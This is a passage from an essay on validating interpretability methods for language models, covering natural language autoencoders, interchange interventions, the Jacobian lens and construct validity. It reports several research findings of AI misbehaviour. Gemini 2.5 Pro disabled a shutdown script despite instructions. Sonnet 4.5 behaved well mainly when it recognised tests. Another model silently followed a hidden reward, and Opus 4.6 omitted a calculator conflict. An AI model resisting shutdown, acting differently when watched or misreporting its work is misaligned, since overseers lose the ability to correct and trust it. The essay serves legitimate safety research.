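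The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original activation. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. In the same step, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions by supervised learning, with the true activations as targets. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from how it wrote after the warm start. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models the researchers studied.

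The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers therefore checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

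The texts also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions about the input, a judge shown only the NLA text for Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83% correctly after the warm start and 86% at the end of training.

The same verbalizer can sometimes label a single SAE feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the feature-sharing site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed SAE directions into a verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and could not explain why it worked.

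### Russian replies to English messages

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch. When Anthropic's auditors ran an NLA over the transcript, the NLA text referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". According to the NLA text, the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian.

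The auditors then counted the names of languages in NLA text for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the language the model would switch to appeared in the NLA text well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. So the mentions of foreign languages were not random.

This led the auditors to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language and answer in it. The auditors searched the training data and found such pairs.

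The case is good evidence that words can lead to discoveries. A prepared test would have required someone to suspect that the model was guessing users' native languages, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led to that discovery. They add that a tool which answers questions about activations might have just guessed "yes" if asked whether the user was Russian. The NLA gave the auditors a good hypothesis but could not have confirmed it. The auditors inferred the fault in the training data themselves and confirmed it by finding the data.

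*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Bazzani and Mossing (2026), provides more systematic evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better when it read NLA text about its own activations than when it read the original passage. Its activations apparently contained information that it could not use when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did well on native language and period from the passage alone, so an NLA has less to reveal about stronger models on these tests.

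NLA text can also reveal something that a model has been trained not to say. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The NLA text contained the word at 14–27% of positions, even though the NLAs had been trained only on the original models.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can also use a description in words to intervene on a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA text mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

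To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction that should stand for "mouse instead of rabbit". They added it to the model's activation at the line break only:

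h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers completely replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, nothing changed. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

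One objection is that a direction built from a text full of the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning anything. The researchers tried to avoid this problem in another experiment, where they asked the model for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed the reward for even numbers in the NLA text to a penalty and steered with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did.

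This is stronger evidence, because the edit changed the reward rather than naming a number to write. The researchers conclude that the NLA text captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld think this goes too far. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state that changed could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would react in the same way. They are right that the experiment can't distinguish between these. Small changes to the prompt also altered the result, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

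### How often the text is wrong

The NLA text for the rabbit couplet also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Researchers call such inventions confabulation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from NLA texts for Claude Opus 4.6 and compare each one with the input. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage did not mention.

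Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting single true claims from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting single false ones, but this pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLA text either contradicted the input or had no support in it. Yet a judge who saw only that text could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When the team trained its own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed flat.

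The percentages need careful reading because an "unsupported" claim can still be true. In the couplet, the word "rabbit" was not yet in the input, so a claim that the line ends in "rabbit" would count as unsupported even if it correctly described the model's plan. But this doesn't account for claims that contradict the input, such as a wrong name for a person named in the passage.

Themes hold up better than details partly because reconstruction seems to depend mostly on themes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took specific claims from the texts of one released NLA and replaced each with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because the method misses some claims that do matter. Still, if a detail doesn't affect the reconstruction score, training does little to make it accurate.

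Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the input and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other measures. When they used the same reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer ordinary training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks even while its reconstructions keep improving.

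### How Anthropic reads the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list several other limits. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. It also writes several hundred tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. The model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

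The warm start also causes problems. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write those first summaries by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about", and their style lasts through training. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026) argues that every NLA text therefore partly reflects Opus 4.5's idea of how a model's thoughts should sound. The warm start can affect the content too, since an NLA that starts from implausible descriptions can learn to reconstruct activations almost as well, according to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*.

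Because of these problems, Anthropic's researchers read NLA text for its themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and check what they can against the input. They also look for confirmation from an independent method before they fully trust a finding. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated a sum as 491, received 492 from a calculator the auditors had rigged, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on it. A separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this account. The text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

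They followed the rules sensibly here, but doing so took judgement, and a less careful reader might have stopped at the word "deception". The need for judgement weakens the claim that words let outsiders assess a finding. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will treat NLA text as testimony and take the lack of any mention of a problem as a sign of innocence. The risk is real because Anthropic already uses NLAs in pre-release audits, including to look for evaluation awareness that a model does not voice. NLAs have also helped auditing agents uncover a hidden motive in a test model.

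Outsiders can still do part of the checking. Anyone with the prompt can see that it contains no white jacket, but someone with access to the model has to run an experiment to find out whether it was planning to write "rabbit".

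## The case for defining features by tests

Some researchers would start with that experiment and treat any description in words as shorthand for its result. On this view, feature 4,117 is whatever passes its test. Another laboratory can repeat the test, and everyone can agree beforehand on what would count as failure. The claim also covers only the kinds of text that somebody has tried.

A reader who sees the label "legal language" may assume that the feature responds to legal meaning rather than to layout, or that the model uses it to reason about law. A good label score does not show that either assumption is true, and Joshi and colleagues note that it does not establish what role the feature plays inside the model.

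Everyday words can also divide things into different categories than the network does. Researchers trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello and used probes to read the board state from its activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that the results were very different depending on whether the researchers described the board in terms of black and white or in terms of whose turn it was. Both descriptions seem natural to a person, and the researchers needed a test to show that the choice mattered.

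*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) repeats a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that makes testing a condition of mechanistic interpretability. Under this definition, an explanation is valid only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and yields predictions that could turn out false. Neural networks are unusually well suited to such tests. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

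### Swapping a value inside an adder

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the main test with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location L, and then adds z. Correct answers can't confirm this, because the total is the same whichever two numbers the network adds first. The researchers therefore use an interchange intervention:

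1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activation at L. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 9.
3. Run the base input again, but put the recorded activation in at L.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would rule out many alternatives, but not all of them. Each number in this source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so the network would also output 12 if L held y + z or x + z. The source (4, 7, 9) separates the hypotheses:

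| What L holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x alone | 9 |
| x + y + z | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If every swap gives the predicted result, both at L and at a location that holds z, then the simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Every change to a quantity in the algorithm then has a matching change in the network, with the same effect on the answer.

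A probe can't establish this, because the network may not use the information that the probe reads. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which that happens.

They also tried the method on two networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences contained nested words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a tree-shaped algorithm gives the right answers. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% and partly matched the algorithm under swaps. A simpler network scored 46% and did not match it.

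### How GPT-2 adds three numbers

In a trained language model, the answer is often a matter of degree. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They didn't know which of its 12 layers, or which directions, might hold a partial sum, so they used a search method. It rotates the activations until a chosen number of directions, 256 in the main results, behaves as closely as possible to the hypothesised quantity when swapped. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

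Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could swap x, y and z separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum scored perfectly, but x + y scored higher than the other two, probably because GPT-2 has access to x when it processes y, but not to z, which comes later. They concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and they got a more accurate account by combining several algorithms and assigning each input to the one that fits it.

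The label "GPT-2 adds the first two numbers first" would be partly right, and the test shows how far it is right at each layer. But a high score can be easy to get. The hypothesis that the network holds the total, x + y + z, scores perfectly at every layer, because it implies little more than that the input determines the answer. A more detailed hypothesis can fail in more ways, so the score means little unless one also knows how detailed the hypothesis is.

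### Editing a feature without the reconstruction error

This kind of test is harder to run on an SAE feature because the SAE does not reconstruct the activation exactly. The activation is h = Dz + e, where z is the SAE's code, Dz is the reconstruction and e is the error. If a researcher changes the code from z to z′ and gives the network Dz′, the network's behaviour may change because of the edit or because e is missing. Leaving out e can substantially worsen the network's performance, as it did for GPT-4's text prediction.

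The solution is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Substituting h = Dz + e gives h′ = Dz′ + e, so the error e stays the same. If z′ = z, then h′ = h and the output doesn't change.

In the toy dictionary, d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for French contracts. Suppose the activation is (3.2, 3.9) and the SAE codes it as 5d₃ = (3, 4), leaving an error of (0.2, −0.1). Halving the feature subtracts 2.5d₃ = (1.5, 2) from the activation and gives (1.7, 1.9). Passing on only the edited reconstruction would give (1.5, 2), which also omits the error.

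When only one feature changes, the formula reduces to adding a multiple of that feature's direction, which is ordinary steering by a measured amount. Because the edit keeps the error e, any information about French contracts that the SAE failed to capture remains there and can still affect the output after the researcher sets the feature to zero. So if the output stays the same, the researcher can conclude that removing this feature made no difference, but not that the network makes no use of information about French contracts. Edits can also give misleading results in other ways, for instance by producing activations that the network would never produce on its own.

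### Checking every step of an interpretation

Interchange interventions judge a hypothesis by the network's final answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that this leaves the steps in between without a direct check. They treat an interpretation as a program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. To compare the two, a researcher must supply one function that translates activations into the program's symbols and another that translates symbols back into activations. The interpretation then has to satisfy four axioms:

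- Component equivalence: starting from the network's own state, each step of the program produces the same symbols as the matching part of the network.
- Prefix equivalence: the program also agrees with the network at each step when it has run by itself from the input.
- Component replaceability: putting one step of the program in place of the matching part of the network leaves the final output unchanged.
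- Prefix replaceability: so does replacing everything up to that step.

Each axiom may fail on a proportion ε of inputs, and researchers estimate ε by counting failures on test data. Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If each of ten steps goes wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole program goes wrong on half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. Given a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)", the network must decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 assignments to try. The network was right 99.76% of the time and appeared to work by brute force. Its first layer grouped the symbols into clauses. In its second layer, 34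 neurons each responded to formulas that certain assignments make true, and strong activity in any one of them produced the answer "satisfiable".

The researchers compared two accounts of what these neurons respond to. A simple account gave each neuron a list of choices, any of which should activate it. A more complicated one used decision trees, which allowed for the fact that some choices make a neuron less active. The error rates below are upper 95% confidence limits:

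| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Keeping the network's answer after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Someone who looked only at the network's answers would have preferred the simple lists, although they are clearly a worse description of the neurons. This is good evidence that testing outputs can't replace testing internal states, even when both tests concern the same mechanism.

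The results also depend on what the researcher counts as a match. The account of the first layer had an error rate below 0.004% when "a or b" counted as the same clause as "b or a", and 85% when the order mattered. Palumbo and colleagues had good reason to ignore the order, since the second layer hardly responds to it. They also tested a published account of how a network does modular addition. It passed when they treated internal states with the same later effects as equal, but one step failed on essentially every input when they rounded the numbers to one decimal place instead. A test makes such decisions visible, so others can object to them. The axioms do not cover whether a person can understand the program, because Palumbo and colleagues consider this subjective and hard to formalise.

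### Words chosen by their effect on output

A test can also produce words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation by the words it makes the model more likely to write.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the amount by which one number in the model's final layer changes when one number at an earlier layer changes slightly. Let h be an activation at the earlier layer and f the final-layer activation at the same token or a later one. The researchers average the table over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

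J = average of ∂f/∂h

They then multiply a new activation by J and use the model's own output table, W, to turn the result into a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest-ranked tokens serve as the description. Averaging across prompts picks out words that the activation tends to lead to in general, since in a single prompt it might lead to a word only because of some peculiarity of that prompt.

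Each token also gets its own direction. The "spider" direction is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. This is an operational definition in Bridgman's sense. Nobody had to name the direction by reading a list of passages.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these directions by giving it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured the amounts c of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation, exchanged the two amounts to get c′, and made the edit

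h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where the columns of V are the two directions. This has the same form as the SAE edit and likewise leaves the rest of the activation alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with an unstated step of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

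The "spider" direction might have contained a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence about spiders. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

Another experiment shows that an accurate label can leave out how a model uses a feature. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped its "Spanish" direction for its "French" one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, so the label would have been accurate in both, but the model depended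 on that direction only when it had to name the language or reason about it.

The lens has several weaknesses. Barez and colleagues note that it works one token at a time, so it has no single direction for a word that a model may split into several tokens, such as "photoperiodism". It lists words without showing how they relate to each other. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it only predicts the next token.

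The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a large swap will behave as the lens predicts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes near one point, whereas the lens uses an average over many points. The evidence therefore has to come from the swaps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and they got more reliable readings by grouping the activations and discarding the bad groups.

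How well the method works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the output table to earlier layers without J. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Both models are much smaller than Claude, and Gurnee and colleagues had left open how their results vary with model size, so the failure casts more doubt on how widely the method applies than on the results for Claude.

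### What an intervention licenses

Researchers can easily claim too much after a successful swap. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, listed here from lowest to highest: association, intervention and counterfactual. Reading refusal from activations is association, and changing how often the model refuses is intervention. An example of a counterfactual claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it had complied with.

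Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Someone who removes a circuit and sees a behaviour disappear may report that they have found the circuit responsible for it. The experiment shows only that this removal stopped the behaviour on the prompts tested, and other removals might have had the same effect.

They describe hypotheses that a set of results can't distinguish as an equivalence class. In the adder, the source (4, 5, 6) leaves x + y, x + z and y + z in one class, and the source (4, 7, 9) separates them. Their own example is two iron filings, one magnetised, that you can tell apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

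The case for defining features by tests is stronger when it rests on a more modest claim. A test shows which hypotheses about a feature remain possible, and often which experiment would distinguish them, but not what the feature "really" means.

### Google DeepMind's turn to concrete tasks

One can go further and judge interpretability by what it enables people to do. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new direction, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can check on today's models. The team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, advises researchers to choose a final goal and then a proxy task, which is a measurable task where success would convince them that they had come closer to the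 goal.

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. It had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could show that the intervention changed the model's behaviour without settling whether "evaluation awareness" was exactly the right name for the direction.

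The DeepMind team had learned the value of proxy tasks from its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The error fell, but the team couldn't tell how much that mattered. It learned more by trying to use the features. For example, it had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. SAEs were still useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, which is also the best argument for verbal explanations. The team now recommends that researchers who can already name a property build a dataset for it and study the property directly.

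Sometimes the simplest test doesn't involve features. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model allowed the shutdown every time.

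Researchers may get better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. The post itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test full of such admissions but miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that when interpretability methods must compete with methods that never look inside the model, those that win the comparison survive, whether or not they produce any understanding.

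The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This answers the complaint only for planted goals, because when a model has picked up a goal by accident, nobody knows the correct answer to check against. Joshi and colleagues suggest using causal analysis to work out when success on a proxy should carry over to new conditions. The pragmatic programme needs some analysis of this kind, because a good score on a proxy doesn't show when that success will carry over.

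### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Safety researchers also ask whether models believe, want or intend things. According to Friedman and Duede, the usual approach is to list the properties a belief should have and look for an internal representation that has them. One such list requires the representation to be accurate where we would expect the model to be right, fit together with the model's other beliefs, occur across many subjects and help produce the model's output. Researchers have looked for such representations with probes that separate true statements from false ones.

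Friedman and Duede object that a representation could pass all these tests without being a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Like belief, acceptance guides action, applies to many subjects and has to be fairly consistent. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays much the same when only the stakes change. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this, and that even designing a suitable dataset would be a research project.

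Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. When a model plans a rhyme, an ending it does not use can still influence how it writes the line. One researcher took this as a sign that the model is not committed to its plan the way a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a fallback open. The internal finding is therefore consistent with the model either having or lacking an intention, and deciding between the two requires observing how the model acts when its plan fails.

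They propose starting instead from behaviour across varied contexts. An experimenter can vary a model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, its tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. They also want the tests to be severe, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis about it were false.

One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for an opinion, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as which cutlery to order. After the models debated the issue or read about it, the experimenters asked again, and both the stated opinions and the choices had shifted. This result holds whether or not models have beliefs, and it matters to anyone who deploys a model for long conversations.

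Friedman and Duede support their view with an example from neuroscience. Some electric fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers who stimulated the whole fish missed a mechanism for filtering signals, and discovered it only after watching the fish hunt and learning that prey produce much more local signals. They had been testing the wrong thing because they didn't know what the fish used its electric sense for. Friedman and Duede accept that a result in one context may not hold in another, and they regard the slower progress as proper caution.

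The main reply comes from psychology, which moved away from strict behaviourism partly because different internal processes can produce the same responses, and psychologists wanted to know which process was at work. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues draw the same comparison for neural networks. A network can also be described at a level between its individual numbers and its observable behaviour, by the algorithm it follows. In the adder, (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) give the same answer for every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart, but a single well-chosen swap can.

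The difference hardly matters for an adder, but it mattered a great deal for Sonnet 4.5, because a model that behaves well on principle looks the same during a test as one that behaves well when it notices a test. Friedman and Duede could answer that the evaluators should have included a situation the model took to be real. That would work, but the evaluators may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether the model took the situation to be real, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act differently when they detect observation. Anthropic got round this problem by changing something inside the model.

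However, the evidence that the change had worked was a rise in bad behaviour, so the internal test depended on a behavioural one. Friedman and Duede want researchers to use internal methods to test hypotheses that come from watching what a model does. This is sound advice for choosing what to test, but when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every situation evaluators can stage, only an internal test can decide between them.

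## The case for treating features as constructs with several tests

People use "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model recognises a test. Anthropic's experiment, in which bad behaviour followed the subtraction of a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations, is evidence about whether the model does this, but neither the direction nor the behaviour is what the term means. People who treat features as constructs apply the same distinction to every feature. They take a feature's name to refer to a property that nobody observes directly, and an operational definition to be a partial indicator of that property, which researchers may later revise or drop.

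On this view, the 100-passage test for feature 4,117 is one way to find out whether the unit tracks legal language, not a definition of "legal language", and it can give the wrong answer. The philosopher Mario Bunge thought the term "operational definition" was a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he preferred "indicator hypotheses", which link an unobservable property to an observable one. Because a hypothesis can be false, Bunge's term avoids Gillies's objection that strict operationalism makes every measurement automatically valid.

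Psychologists may have worked this way even when they talked like strict operationalists. In the historical study *Operationism in psychology*, Feest (2005) argues that scientists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying" how they used a concept (quoted in the encyclopedia). In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, Feest gives the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. In these tests, encountering a word affects how people respond to it later, whether or not they remember encountering it. The tests let researchers start working with the concept before they understood it well.

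### A network of expected results

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what evidence psychologists should have before they publish a test. An employer who asks applicants to manipulate blocks only needs to know whether the scores predict good work, but no single outcome can show whether a questionnaire measures anxiety. The committee introduced the term "construct validity" for cases like the questionnaire. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explained how to investigate it.

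They imagine a "test X" whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist reports only this correlation, there is no interpretation to dispute. If the psychologist also claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. The two interpretations predict different results when the threat is to the students' money rather than their grades.

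Other results can help decide between the interpretations. In the example, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. None of these results defines anxiety, but together they make the first interpretation much more likely.

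Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects properties with one another and with observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. Some of the laws must involve things people can observe, and the steps from the construct to the observations must be public. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same property. Physicists can therefore speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, although no single procedure works for both.

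This makes the meaning of a construct vague while the network is incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this, and wrote that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is when they know all the laws involving it. They also pointed out that people with different networks in mind will judge the same evidence differently. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, a result that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may count against the test for the first. Researchers studying "deception" in language models can easily run into the same problem.

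A test can also become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. People once judged temperature by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch, but different observers got the same readings from them, and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading every time, so people came to trust thermometers over touch. Similarly, a researcher might first accept an intervention on feature 4,117 because its results fit the label "legal language", and later use the intervention to correct the label.

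A failed prediction has three possible explanations: the test doesn't measure the property, the theory about the property is wrong, or the experiment was poor. Suppose feature 4,117 is thought to track legal language but activates on church liturgy. It may not track legal language. The network may treat legal and ritual wording as one thing, in which case the researcher's idea of legal language needs to change. Or the passage may have come from a book of church law, which would make it a poor test case.

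With three explanations to choose from, a researcher could excuse any failure. To prevent this, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the theory or the test to check the new version on fresh data, normally before publishing it. In the meantime, people should not use the test for practical decisions. Psychologists have often ignored these demanding rules. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

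### When the method produces the correlation

Two measures can agree because they measure the same property, or because they measure different properties in the same way. To distinguish these cases, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring at least two properties, each by at least two methods that differ as much as possible, and comparing all the correlations. Agreement between different methods of measuring one property is convergent evidence, and a lack of agreement between measures of properties that are supposed to differ is discriminant evidence.

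In one study they discuss, psychologists used interviews and a checklist of traits to measure people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses. When both attitudes were measured by interview, they correlated at 0.64, which alone would suggest a general attitude towards authority. When one was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlation was only 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which attitude the interview measured. The interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10, so they were not measuring the same thing.

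Instruments can have the same effect. In a 1937 study of animals' drives, measurements of hunger and thirst in an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as two measurements of the same drive in the wheel. Measurements of hunger in the wheel and in an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48.

A method effect could also pass for a finding in interpretability. Suppose researchers want to know whether models that suspect a test also distrust the user. A judge reads NLA text for several hundred transcripts and scores each one for both properties, and the scores correlate at 0.64. The researchers then train a probe for each property and calculate the remaining correlations. All the numbers here are invented:

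| | Suspects a test (NLA) | Distrusts user (NLA) | Suspects a test (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distrusts user (NLA)** | 0.64 | | |
| **Suspects a test (probe)** | 0.40 | 0.08 | |
| **Distrusts user (probe)** | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

These numbers come from a simple model. Each NLA score is 0.5 times the property, plus 0.77 times the drama of the NLA's prose on that transcript, plus noise. Each probe score is 0.8 times the property plus noise. The two properties correlate at only 0.2, and neither is related to the prose. If every quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the correlations within each method are:

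Two NLA scores: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.05 + 0.59 = 0.64

Two probe scores: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.13

Almost all of the 0.64 therefore comes from the prose. Researchers who don't know the formulas can still see the problem in the table. NLA and probe scores for the same property correlate at 0.40, well above the 0.08 for different properties measured by different methods, so both methods detect something of each property. But the NLA score for suspecting a test correlates more strongly with the NLA score for distrust (0.64) than with the probe score for suspecting a test (0.40). Campbell and Fiske wanted measures to pass this second comparison as well, though they thought most measures of individual differences would fail it.

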